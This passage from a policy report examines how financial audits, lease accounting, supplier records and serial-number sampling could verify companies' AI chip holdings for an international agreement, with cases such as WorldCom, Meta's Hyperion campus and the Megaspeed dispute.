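For Alphabet's $91.4 billion of purchases in 2025 and a tolerable misstatement of $3.97 billion, *n* is 69. An auditor would also examine the largest items individually, and would need fewer selections if it had tested the controls and found they worked. To look for $156 million of false purchases, the price of 5,000 H100s, the auditor would need about 1,750 selections. That is much more work but still feasible, so the precision of an audit is largely a choice about what investors need. A bigger sample of recorded purchases would still miss anything the company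 had failed to record.

### WorldCom

Auditors can miss even errors well above materiality. WorldCom, a US telephone company, paid other carriers to use their networks. These fees were running costs that it should have deducted from profit immediately, but in 2001 and early 2002 its finance staff recorded about $3.8 billion of them as property and equipment. Without these entries, the company would have reported a loss for 2001 instead of a profit. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, gave the 2001 accounts a clean opinion.

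WorldCom's internal audit department, run by Cynthia Cooper, found the entries in the spring of 2002. While reviewing capital spending, the auditors noticed that the finance department's figures didn't agree with one another. Staff explained part of the difference as "prepaid capacity", a term nobody could satisfactorily define. Gene Morse, one of Cooper's auditors, searched the company's electronic ledger and traced the amounts from the cost accounts to the asset accounts. No invoices or equipment justified the transfers. The chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, asked Cooper to postpone the review, but she took the matter to the board's audit committee. WorldCom announced the error in June and filed for bankruptcy in July.

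Morse had a great advantage over Andersen, WorldCom's outside auditor, because he could search the full ledger. WorldCom had refused Andersen that access, and Andersen had accepted the refusal and carried on. A verifier who received only printed extracts from a fixed-asset register would be in Andersen's position, so an agreement should let the verifier search the ledger directly.

An audit's chance of catching a fraud also depends on whether the fraud adds assets to the books or removes them. WorldCom overstated its assets, and a book-to-floor check could have exposed the false entries because no physical assets matched them. A company hiding chips could do the reverse and record real servers as running costs instead of property. This would lower its profit, whereas auditors usually expect a dishonest company to inflate it. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within weeks of WorldCom's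 collapse, and auditors now have to test the entries companies use to adjust their books. These changes make both kinds of fraud harder, but auditors still look mainly for manipulated profit.

### Whether a foreign verifier could trust the auditor

Companies pay their own auditors, and Alphabet has used EY since 1999. A committee of outside directors hires the auditor and the PCAOB inspects its work, but these safeguards are designed to protect investors in US markets. A Chinese verifier would be relying on a firm that a US company pays and a US regulator supervises, and the firm would have no duty to show it working papers. A US verifier would face a similar problem in China, which restricts foreign access to audit papers.

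Section 13(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, as amended in 1977, requires listed companies to keep accurate books "in reasonable detail" and to maintain the controls described above. Paragraph (3) lifts these duties in matters of national security for anyone who cooperates with the head of a responsible federal department or agency, on the agency head's specific written directive issued under the president's authority. The directive must state the facts that justify it and expires after a year unless the agency head renews it. Each October, the agency head must send a summary to the House and Senate intelligence committees.

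In May 2006, President George W. Bush assigned his function under this paragraph to the Director of National Intelligence through the White House's *Assignment of Function Relating to Granting of Authority* (2006). Compliance Week reported that the move surprised several securities lawyers, and that it was legal but apparently couldn't be widely applied.

The exception removes only duties and liability under the record-keeping and control rules, and doesn't by its own terms permit a company to publish false accounts. But because a company's duty to keep an accurate register comes from those rules, a US agency could in principle direct a hyperscaler to keep a government AI cluster out of its ordinary records, and the company could agree without breaking any record-keeping law. The cluster might be small enough to make no material difference to the published accounts.

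A foreign verifier could not find out whether such a directive existed, because the statute sends the summaries only to the two committees. The verifier might reasonably suspect one even if none existed. The United States could promise in the agreement not to use the exception for AI chips, and perhaps change the statute, but the verifier would still have to trust that the promise was being kept. Such directives would probably cover classified work, which is also where a rival state would most expect to find undeclared chips.

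### Checks made to order

A verifier need not accept the materiality threshold that suits investors. Accountants also carry out attestation engagements, in which they test a statement about something other than a company's accounts, such as its greenhouse-gas emissions or the security of its cloud services. They could similarly test a statement that a company held 400,000 AI chips of certain types at certain sites on 31 December.

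In an examination, the most thorough type of attestation, the accountant gathers enough evidence to give an opinion on whether the statement is right in all material respects. A review involves less work and gives less assurance. Either would need clear criteria, so the agreement would have to settle which processors count, whether broken and spare ones do, and when a delivered chip becomes part of the stock. It could also specify how many chips would make an error material.

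Suppose that it chose 1,000 chips, and that accountants wanted a 95% chance of finding an error of that size. The formula that nuclear inspectors use gives

*n = 400,000 × (1 − 0.05<sup>1/1,000</sup>) ≈ 1,200*

Checking that many serial numbers from the declaration would detect 1,000 missing chips. Checking about as many randomly chosen chips on the floor against the declaration would detect 1,000 undeclared chips in the same buildings. If the material error were 16 chips, auditors would need about 68,000 checks, or one chip in six. Software that reads every chip's serial number could make a full count easier, but somebody would have to test the software.

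A register with one line per rack wouldn't be detailed enough for this work. Under PCAOB standards, an auditor who uses company information must consider whether it is detailed enough for the purpose.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out a fixed list of steps and reports the results without giving an opinion. The two sides to a treaty could write the list themselves:

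1. Obtain every payment above a set amount to chip makers, server makers and their resellers, and follow it to the register and the declaration.
2. Ask each supplier to confirm directly how many chips it delivered, and where.
3. Search research, maintenance and construction costs for server invoices.
4. Choose positions at random from the floor plan of each data centre, read the serial numbers and look for them in the declaration.
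5. Compare the sites on electricity bills and insurance policies with the declared sites.

Most of these steps start outside the register, so they can reveal omissions. They also leave less to the accountant's judgement, which should appeal to a verifier who doesn't trust the accountant's home government. The agreement could also let the verifier choose the accounting firm, or require one firm from each side.

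In this type of engagement, the accountant has no duty to look beyond the list, so a company that knew in advance which suppliers and cost accounts the accountant would examine could use others. The verifier could reduce this risk by choosing some of the suppliers and accounts after the year had ended, when the company could no longer change whom it had paid.

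## Chips that ownership records miss or misplace

An auditor could confirm every entry in a company's register even if the company was using a million chips that aren't in it. Accounting rules assign an asset to the company that controls its economic value, which is usually the legal owner but can be a company that leases the asset for most of its life. For an AI agreement, it matters more who can run the chips. When Google buys a server and installs it in its own building, Google both controls the server's economic value and can run it. But large AI developers also use chips that other companies own, sometimes in buildings that belong to yet another company.

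### Leases and cloud contracts

US accounting rules divide leases into two types. In a finance lease, the user keeps the equipment for most of its useful life or pays for nearly all its value, so it records the equipment under property and equipment, alongside what it has bought. An operating lease is more like ordinary rental. The user records a right to use the equipment on a separate line and values that right based on the remaining rent payments.

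At the end of June 2026, Alphabet's $321.2 billion of property and equipment included $5.5 billion of finance-leased assets. It also had $17.7 billion of operating lease assets. Alphabet mainly leases data centres, land and offices, so neither lease figure measures chips.

A company can keep a lease of 12 months or less off its balance sheet and record only the rent. In June 2026, Alphabet signed a short-term lease that commits it to about $5.8 billion in payments, but it did not name the lessor or the property. At $3 an hour, the rate Epoch AI assumed for CoreWeave's Blackwell processors, $5.8 billion would rent about 220,000 of them for a year. Alphabet may have leased something else, but a short-term chip lease of that size would add nothing to its property and equipment.

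A cloud contract is a lease only if it gives the customer control of particular machines, and often it doesn't. If the cloud company sets aside specific servers and can't swap them, the customer may have to record an asset. If the cloud company can supply any 50,000 H100s it likes, the customer has bought a service and records only an expense, even though it could train the same model either way.

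| Arrangement | On the user's books | On the owner's books |
|---|---|---|
| Finance lease | Property and equipment | Usually money owed by the user, with no chips |
| Operating lease | Operating lease asset | Usually property and equipment |
| Lease of 12 months or less | Rent, as a cost | Usually property and equipment |
| Lease signed but not begun | Part of a total in the notes | Property and equipment, or nothing if the owner hasn't bought the chips yet |
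| Cloud contract | Service cost | Property and equipment |
| Separate vehicle outside the user's group | An investment, a lease or a guarantee | The vehicle's property and equipment |

Leased chips can also be missing from the property and equipment of both the owner and the user. When classifying a lease, the owner can count an unrelated insurer's guarantee of what the equipment will be worth when the lease ends, but the user cannot. The owner can therefore conclude that it has in effect sold the chips and replace them with a financial claim, while the user concludes that it is only renting them. Both companies would be following the rules. A verifier could find these chips by adding operating lease assets to the companies' property and equipment, but that would count most other rented chips twice.

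### Leases that have not begun

A lease goes on the balance sheet when the owner makes the property available. For example, a lease signed in 2026 for a data hall that opens in 2029 stays in the notes to the accounts for three years (Sean, 2026, *Leases Not Yet Commenced*).

These notes now contain very large sums. In February 2026, the rating agency Moody's counted $662 billion of future payments by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on leases for data centres that don't exist yet. That figure excludes purchase contracts and guarantees. 杨's *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍，飙升至2.8万亿美元* reports a later Moody's count that puts the leases above $1 trillion. Adding $1.57 trillion of purchase commitments and $137 billion of guarantees brings the companies' off-balance-sheet obligations to about $2.8 trillion.

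Reuters counted $1.09 trillion in lease commitments not yet on the balance sheets of five companies, based on their filings (*AI data-center race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech*, The Spokesman-Review, 2026). Microsoft had $329 billion, Meta $279 billion, Oracle $260 billion, Amazon $137 billion and Alphabet $85 billion. The total is nearly four times the lease liabilities already on their balance sheets. By November, Sean put the total at about $1.3 trillion. Alphabet's share had grown 53% in a single quarter, to $130.5 billion.

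Most of this money will probably pay for buildings and power, not chips. Oracle's leases generally run for 15 to 19 years, about three times as long as companies expect a server to last. Amazon's total also includes warehouses, offices and aircraft. A verifier therefore can't convert the payments into a number of chips, and the totals don't include addresses. The totals are more useful as a warning that a company expects to fill a lot of new space.

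The start of a lease doesn't mean that chips are running. Moody's warns in *Power without delivery* that a finished data centre may still be waiting for electricity, and that the gap between announced and working capacity may be increasingly hard to see from financial disclosures alone. It suggests that lenders use satellite images to check progress, which a verifier could do too.

### Meta's Hyperion campus

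The financing of Hyperion, a data-centre campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana, separates the buildings from the chips. In October 2025, Meta announced a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Blue Owl's funds took 80% of the venture and Meta kept 20%. Bond investors lent part of the money.

The venture's budget of about $27 billion covers the buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and network connections, but not servers. The venture owns the campus, while Meta manages the construction and has agreed to lease the whole site when it is ready. Meta will presumably buy the chips and enter them in its own register, as it does elsewhere, although it could lease them from a second vehicle.

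Meta treats the Hyperion venture as a separate entity and its own 20% stake as an investment, so the buildings aren't in Meta's property and equipment. The future rent belongs in Meta's total for leases not yet begun, but that total also covers other data centres, energy infrastructure and network equipment, so a reader can't tell how much is for Hyperion. The leases initially last only four years, with options to extend, so the total may not include rent for later years. Meta has also promised the venture a capped payment if Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the campus has lost too much value.

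A verifier who looked for undeclared data centres only among the buildings Meta owns would miss a $27 billion campus that Meta leases from a venture. Searching the location field in Meta's fixed-asset register would reveal the campus once Meta's servers arrived, if Meta had recorded them properly. If the venture also bought the chips, neither search would find the campus, and the verifier would need Meta's leases or the venture's own books.

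Whether a group includes a separate entity in its accounts doesn't show who runs the entity's chips. Alphabet, for example, leaves out entities when it doesn't direct the activities that matter most to their economic performance. For an entity set up to hold a data centre, those activities might be borrowing money or finding the next tenant. A company could therefore be the entity's only customer and decide what every chip computes, yet still leave the entity out of its accounts.

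Guarantees can give a company a claim on a site that it neither owns nor uses. Alphabet has promised to cover certain payments for other companies' data centres if those companies default, and in return it can take over the leases for its own use. Its maximum exposure under these promises was $43.8 billion in June 2026, up from $16.9 billion six months earlier. By September, its backstops and guarantees for data centres and power equipment totalled $98.5 billion, Rijo reports. Taking over a lease would give Alphabet space for its own chips, but not necessarily the chips already in the building.

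### Chips owned and chips used

Much of the computing power behind the leading AI models is rented. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and running their models for customers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% interval | H100-equivalents owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Very few |
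| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | About 5 million, across all of Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Very few |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Part of Meta's fleet |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | About 550,000, at two Memphis sites |

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, some 15% of the world total implied by Epoch AI's ownership figures. Their own registers would contain almost none of these chips, which were on the books of cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A verifier could have a complete list of chips by owner and still not realise that OpenAI was probably one of the largest users.

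For Google, by contrast, ownership overstates how many chips its AI lab uses. On Epoch AI's central estimates, Google DeepMind used roughly a third of Google's chips, with an interval from a fifth to a half. The rest served cloud customers and Google's other products. According to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Alphabet's managers told analysts that they give priority to developing frontier AI, then divide capacity among Search, YouTube and the cloud business. This order of priority doesn't show how many chips each part gets.

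Epoch AI's best evidence of use is power capacity. OpenAI has disclosed that its capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into a roughly 17-fold rise in computing power, from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. A verifier who relied on OpenAI's property and equipment would have missed nearly all of that growth.

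Companies that own very large fleets of chips also rent chips from others. On the same call, an analyst asked about capacity from third parties such as SpaceX. Alphabet's managers said they would use such capacity in the short term to meet large customers' needs, although it costs more. Epoch AI lists Google and Anthropic among the companies that rent from SpaceX. If Google sold this capacity to a cloud customer, SpaceX would own the chips, Google would bill for them and the customer would run its model on them.

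### One TPU in three places

Until 2026, it was easy to tell who owned Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), because Google kept the ones it bought. In the second quarter of that year, Alphabet began recording revenue from selling TPU systems to customers for use on their own premises. It had signed only a few agreements and expected to record most of the revenue in 2027.

Alphabet could now account for three identical TPUs in three different ways. A TPU that Google installs in its own data centre is recorded as property and equipment. One that Google plans to sell is recorded as inventory and doesn't depreciate. One delivered to a customer leaves Alphabet's books when the customer gains control of it. Google could later install the inventory chip in its own data centre, which would move it to property and equipment. A customer's contract may also include a right to return the hardware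 to Google.

Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion in December 2025 to $10.0 billion in June 2026. If the whole increase were v7 chips at $12,000 each, it would amount to about 630,000 chips. The real number is probably much lower, because inventory also includes phones, spare components, half-finished systems and the other parts of a TPU rack. But if even a tenth of the increase was v7 chips, a declaration based only on property and equipment would omit about 63,000 of them.

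Estimates based on capex would omit them too. Alphabet's cash flow statement lists a $7.7 billion outflow for inventory under operating activities, separately from its $80.6 billion of property and equipment purchases. The revenue figures don't make up for this omission, because Alphabet combines TPU sales with the rest of Google Cloud. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that cloud revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and that managers attributed the growth partly to TPU systems.

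Chips held as inventory are easier to verify in one respect, because auditors usually attend counts of goods for sale. Someone from outside Google is therefore more likely to have counted the TPUs it holds for sale than the ones training its models.

### Anthropic's orders through Broadcom

Some TPUs may never enter Google's accounts. In late 2025, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that Anthropic had ordered $10 billion of TPU racks and then another $11 billion, for delivery in 2026. Google designed the chips, but Anthropic was buying them from Broadcom.

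Epoch AI estimates that 1 GW of capacity corresponds to about 600,000 chips. If Anthropic's $21 billion bought 1 GW, it would be paying

*$21 billion ÷ 600,000 = $35,000 per chip*

That is nearly three times the $12,000 that Epoch AI estimates for a v7 chip, presumably because a complete rack also includes memory, networking, cooling and other suppliers' parts. Dividing the $21 billion by $12,000 would give 1.75 million chips. Broadcom's revenue is therefore a poor guide to chip numbers unless the verifier knows how much of it came from bare chips and how much from racks.

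The orders also weaken one of the better checks on Google. When Broadcom sold TPUs only to Google, a verifier could compare Broadcom's TPU revenue with Google's declaration and ask about any shortfall. Now Google could answer that the missing chips went to Anthropic. To check that, a verifier would need Broadcom's sales by customer, and then the records of Anthropic or whoever financed its purchase. Epoch AI assigned every TPU to Google in its ownership data for 2025, but planned to revisit this because of Broadcom's sales to outside customers.

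Anthropic also rents TPUs from Google. In October 2025, the two companies announced that Anthropic would have access to up to 1 million of them, with well over 1 GW due in 2026. At 600,000 chips per gigawatt, 1 million TPUs would need about 1.7 GW, so the figures are at least consistent. The rented chips belong in Google's property and equipment, while the Broadcom chips would be on Anthropic's books if it owned them outright. Adding the million to the Broadcom orders could count some chips twice, because the companies didn't announce how many chips are in both.

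### A chip company between Google and Meta

In 2026, Google and the investment firm Blackstone set up Crux AI, a joint venture that rents out TPUs. Blackstone committed an initial $5 billion of equity and expected the first 500 megawatts of capacity to be running in 2027. That is about 300,000 chips at Epoch AI's ratio of chips to power. Google supplies the TPUs, software and services, and a Google executive became the venture's chief executive.

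*Inside Blackstone's Bid to Rule Over AI Financing* (Campbell) describes the $5 billion as the price of the 500 MW of TPUs, which implies about $17,000 per chip. But Rijo reports that Alphabet's expected future revenue includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI. If that contract covers the same 500 MW, it implies $56,000 per chip. Neither price is a reliable basis for counting chips, because the contract probably includes more than hardware and the venture can borrow on top of its equity.

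Google owns a minority stake in Crux AI. Alphabet can count its contract with the venture as future revenue only because it leaves the venture out of its consolidated accounts, which exclude sales within the group. The TPUs will therefore leave Google's books when the venture gains control of them, even though Google's software and services will still help run them.

Meta may become the main user. In December 2026, *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Meta was close to a five-year lease for three-quarters of the 500 MW, though the terms could still change. Meta would then use around 225,000 chips that Google designed and Crux AI owns.

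### Declaring by site and operator

One remedy is to declare each chip's site, operator and owner. The operator is the company that controls access to the machines and can install, move or disconnect them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already starts from clusters and their locations. Adding the operator and owner would cover leased chips, chips held in separate legal vehicles and chips held for sale, wherever they appeared in the accounts.

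Suppose Company A keeps 70,000 chips in its own data centre and 30,000 in one that Company B runs, where B has 50,000 of its own:

| Owner | Site 1, run by A | Site 2, run by B | Owner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 70,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Company B | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Site total | 70,000 | 80,000 | 150,000 |

Both sets of totals count the same chips, so each must add up to 150,000. If A omits its 30,000 chips at Site 2, the owners' totals add up to only 120,000, and B's declaration for the site reveals the omission unless B helps hide the chips. At Site 1, A files both declarations, so it can leave 10,000 chips out of both, and both totals fall to 140,000. The method therefore works best when different companies own and operate the chips. It adds much less for a hyperscaler's in-house compute, where one company would file both declarations.

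Adding the owner and site declarations would give 300,000 chips, twice the true number. Users' declarations could inflate the total further. If Crux AI's 300,000 TPUs were listed under both their owner and an operator, and Meta declared the 225,000 it was renting, a careless reader would count 825,000. Double counting is easy to do, and Epoch AI did it with Oracle's Nvidia chips.

The simplest way to avoid missing or misplacing chips is to give each chip one entry, under its serial number, and record its owner, site and operator there. Each country's total would then be calculated from the chips' sites alone. These sites would have to include factories and warehouses, because Google uses outside manufacturers for its inventory and a TPU awaiting sale may not be in a data centre. Everyone would also have to declare their chips as of the same date, or a chip that moved in late December could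 appear at two sites or at neither.

Counting by site assigns chips to the country that can physically seize or disconnect them, even when the user is elsewhere, as with Chinese firms that rent computing power abroad. If an agreement limited how much each developer could use, the verifier would also need usage records. Many customers can share one chip in a day, so it makes sense to measure use in chip-hours. A million chips running all year provide 8.76 billion chip-hours, and a cloud company can use its billing records to divide them among customers.

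Billing records would cover most of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use. They might not cover Google DeepMind's use, because Google can give chips to its own laboratory without issuing an external bill. The verifier would then need the logs of the software that assigns jobs to machines, which financial auditors would rarely have a reason to test.

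## Drawing up a yearly chip balance from the register

If every chip has one entry recording its owner, operator and site, a verifier can draw up a yearly balance for chips, much as nuclear inspectors do for plutonium. The company's books predict how many chips it should hold at the end of the year:

*book count = opening count + receipts − retirements − transfers out*

Somebody then counts the chips. Any shortfall against the book count corresponds to material unaccounted for (MUF) at a nuclear plant. The figures below are for an invented company.

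| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening count, 1 January | 4,000,000 |
| Receipts | + 1,500,000 |
| Retirements | − 200,000 |
| Transfers to other companies | − 100,000 |
| Book count, 31 December | 5,200,000 |
| Physical count | 5,185,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 15,000 (0.29%) |

Chips are separate objects, like fuel assemblies, so the gap should be zero and the verifier should ask about all 15,000, even though a gap of 0.29% would be a good result at a plutonium plant. There may be ordinary explanations. For example, the company might find that 9,000 were at a repair firm, 4,000 were in transit between two sites, and technicians had scrapped 1,500 without telling the finance department, which would leave only 500 unexplained.

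Errors in opposite directions can also offset each other. A gap of 15,000 could mean that 40,000 entries have no matching chip and 25,000 chips have no entry. The 25,000 unrecorded chips should worry a verifier more than the gap itself, but comparing totals would not reveal them. The company therefore has to match serial numbers, which gives a separate list for each kind of error.

Counting racks would be much quicker than counting chips, since 5.2 million chips fill only about 72,000 racks of 72. But a rack count would miss chips taken out of individual racks, and taking one from each would remove about 72,000 chips.

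### Where each figure comes from

Each term in the balance has a counterpart in nuclear accountancy and at least one outside record that could confirm it.

| Term | Company's record | Outside record | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening count | Last year's closing count | Suppliers' sales in earlier years | Verified initial inventory |
| Receipts | Delivery log and register | Suppliers' invoices, customs entries | Shipper's and receiver's reports |
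| Retirements | Disposal entries | Recyclers' certificates | Entries for waste and losses |
| Transfers out | Transfer entries | New owner's declaration, export papers | Matching reports from two plants |
| Physical count | Technicians' inventory | Serial numbers that inspectors read themselves | Physical inventory, with independent measurements |

The opening count is the weakest figure in the first year, because no verifier has checked an earlier one. If the company leaves out 300,000 chips at the start and never records them later, every yearly balance will still add up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes first locating chips, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring chip factories, and then keeping track of the chips. For chips bought before the agreement, a verifier would have to reconstruct the opening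 count from old purchase records, roughly as inspectors reconstructed South Africa's uranium production.

### Checking a sample

Inspectors who can't count every chip can use Yonadav Shavit's random checks of serial numbers. If a share *p* of the listed chips is missing, the number of checks that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip is

*n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)*

If 1% are missing, *n* is 299. The size of the fleet hardly matters, but the size of the violation matters a great deal:

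| Missing from a list of 5.2 million | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 52,000 (1%) | 299 |
| 15,000 (0.29%) | about 1,040 |
| 5,000 | about 3,100 |
| 1,000 | about 15,600 |
| 16 | about 888,000 |

If inspectors find all 299 chips in the sample, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 52,000 are missing, but that limit is too high to be very reassuring. Estimating how many chips are missing takes more work than finding one missing chip. If 15,000 were missing, inspectors would need about 11,000 checks to estimate the number to within roughly 5,000.

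These figures assume that inspectors can pick chips from the whole list. If the missing chips all belong to one of 20 sites and inspectors visit only five, chosen at random, they have a 75% chance of not visiting that site, however many chips they check elsewhere.

The sample also gives no information about unlisted sites, because an unlisted chip can't be selected. Suppose the company received 1.7 million chips, recorded 1.5 million and sent the other 200,000 to a hidden building. The opening, book and physical counts would stay the same, as would the gap of 15,000. Inspectors could find the 200,000 only through someone else's record of what the company received.

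### Confirming receipts

Nvidia's invoices may not name the company whose chip balance is being drawn up because, as Epoch AI notes, Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors. Nvidia's invoice might name a server maker, whose own invoice might name a reseller, and only the reseller's invoice would name the company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, individual chips also become much harder to trace once they are inside complete servers.

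Sellers sometimes do part of this work. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) relays a report that Nvidia asked the server makers Dell and Super Micro to check that their customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought.

A serial number makes hardware much easier to trace. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes how Bloomberg's reporters traced a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that a Shanghai company had offered as collateral for a loan. The lender's filing included the serial number. The reporters entered it into a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, had made the rack. Gigabyte cited company policy in declining to tell them who had first bought it. A verifier entitled to that information could have continued tracing the rack from buyer to buyer.

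Customs entries are useful because they go to a government that may have no interest in protecting the buyer. They can also confirm transfers abroad. But if an importer describes a rack only as a "server", the entry doesn't show how many AI chips the rack contains. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

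By contrast, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even at $15,000 per H100-equivalent, the central estimate is worth about $10 billion, more than 700 times the value of the shipments that C4ADS identified. Smugglers also use other routes, and a search of shipping papers can miss chips not listed in them.

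A verifier has fewer companies to ask further up the supply chain. A foundry prints chips on silicon wafers, and a packaging plant joins each chip to stacks of fast memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of that memory.

Wafer counts are a poor check on their own because some chips on each wafer don't work. Suppose a wafer has room for 60 chips and 80% of them work. The company would then need 31,250 wafers to get its 1.5 million chips. If 85% worked, the same wafers would yield about 94,000 more chips, six times the gap in the balance. The packaging plant's count of finished chips that passed testing would be a much better check.

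A verifier can also check the chip count against the number of memory stacks used. If each chip needs eight stacks, 1.5 million chips need 12 million. A verifier who learned that the packaging plant had used 13.6 million stacks for this company would have reason to ask about another 200,000 chips, the number in the hidden building. The match would never be exact, because some stacks break or wait in storage.

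### Chips without an outside seller

When a company designs its own chips, the verifier has no independent seller's list of finished processors. Nvidia can say which serial numbers it issued and who bought the chips, but Google probably controls the numbering of its own TPUs, so no outsider could confirm that its list was complete.

The verifier can still use suppliers' records. Broadcom sells Google finished TPUs, and its invoices presumably show how many. That count would be far better evidence than the $12–13 billion of revenue from which Epoch AI had to infer the number. The foundry, the memory makers, the packaging plant and the firms that assemble the servers also keep records. If Google stopped using Broadcom and ordered directly from the foundry, the verifier would lose Broadcom's ledger, but the foundry's customer records would then list Google.

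The verifier would mostly be comparing parts with chips, and would need Google's design documents to know how many parts each chip contains.

### Confirming retirements

Suppose the company scrapped 150,000 chips but recorded 200,000 retirements and moved the other 50,000 to a hidden site. Those 50,000 would be missing from both the books and the inspectors' count at the declared sites, so the gap between the two would still be 15,000. These false retirements correspond to the "MUF tuners" in nuclear accounts.

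Recyclers' certificates could expose the false entries if they listed processors individually. Companies have a strong reason to demand serial numbers for destroyed storage drives, because drives hold customers' data, but less reason to demand them for processors. A recycler might record the rest of a server only by weight. The recycler also works for the company that wants the certificate, so an inspector should watch the destruction of large batches or check the remains. If the company sells a chip second-hand, it should record a transfer, since the chip still works and the new owner should declare it.

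### Property-tax returns

Loudoun County, Virginia, has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres and charges their owners a yearly tax on the computers inside. The tax covers equipment in the county on 1 January, the day after the example balance closes. The county loses money when a company leaves servers off its return, so its officials, unlike financial auditors, look mainly for omissions.

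But Loudoun's published data don't allow a match. The county's revenue totals combine many companies, and Virginia law generally prohibits officials from disclosing an individual return. The tax is also based on the equipment's cost and age rather than the number of chips. If a county valued new equipment at 50% of its cost and old equipment at 10% (percentages chosen for illustration), a taxable value of $1 billion could represent new servers that cost $2 billion or old ones that cost $10 billion.

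A verifier with access to the returns could also check them against the company's chip declarations. If a company declared no chips in the county but paid tax there on $2 billion of new computers, it would have to explain what they were. But the company fills in its own return, so if it were hiding servers from a treaty, it could leave them off the return too, which would also lower its tax.

### The Megaspeed count

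Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power, is at the centre of the largest public dispute over such a mismatch. US officials have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted chips to China. Epoch AI quotes Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000 processors, or 37% of the imports.

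Megaspeed denies any illegal transfer. The company said inspections by the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's investment ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of violations, according to NDTV's *Megaspeed Reacts To Illegal Ops Allegations Amid Ex-Executive's Nvidia Links*. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* reports that the company hired an American law firm in November 2026 to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors. Megaspeed did not say how many processors it owned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

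According to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that its checks had found everything where it should be. In December, Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses that held the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips were there. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware.

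Stored chips could explain part of the gap. A letter published by Senator Cotton's office cites a report that US officials found chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Timing could explain another part. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors in November 2025, worth about $787 million. If the import total includes these processors and Nvidia had finished counting before they arrived, they would account for about a third of the missing 50,000.

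The seller's records were unreliable too. Nvidia gave US officials a count of chips sold to Megaspeed through other companies, and Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg found the count 50,000 too low. The two gaps of 50,000 may or may not involve the same chips. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm* relays The New York Times' finding that more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, although Nvidia had blocked sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. The Times based its finding partly on shipping records. A verifier who relied only on Nvidia's account of its sales could have missed those deliveries.

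Orders would have been a worse starting point than imports, because a buyer can cancel an order, and a deposit and a purchase contract may cover the same machines. Mediafax's *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation of 110 contracts, orders, advances and financing agreements from 2024 and 2025. Reuters valued them at $13.3 billion, nearly three times the value of the recorded imports. The documents don't prove that anyone shipped the equipment illegally to China.

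The US government has not publicly established where the missing chips are either. It added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the reason was a risk that chips could reach unauthorised users. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the chips had left his country, while Malaysian officials were still checking whether Megaspeed had re-exported any.

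The mismatch was large enough to justify an investigation, but nobody has published a count that could resolve it. Such a count would need to cover every warehouse and data centre on one date and match serial numbers against sellers' and importers' records. Even then, it could be out of date the next day if someone moved the chips. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a claim from unnamed sources that servers abroad passed inspection before someone dismantled them and shipped the chips to China.

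### How precise the balance must be

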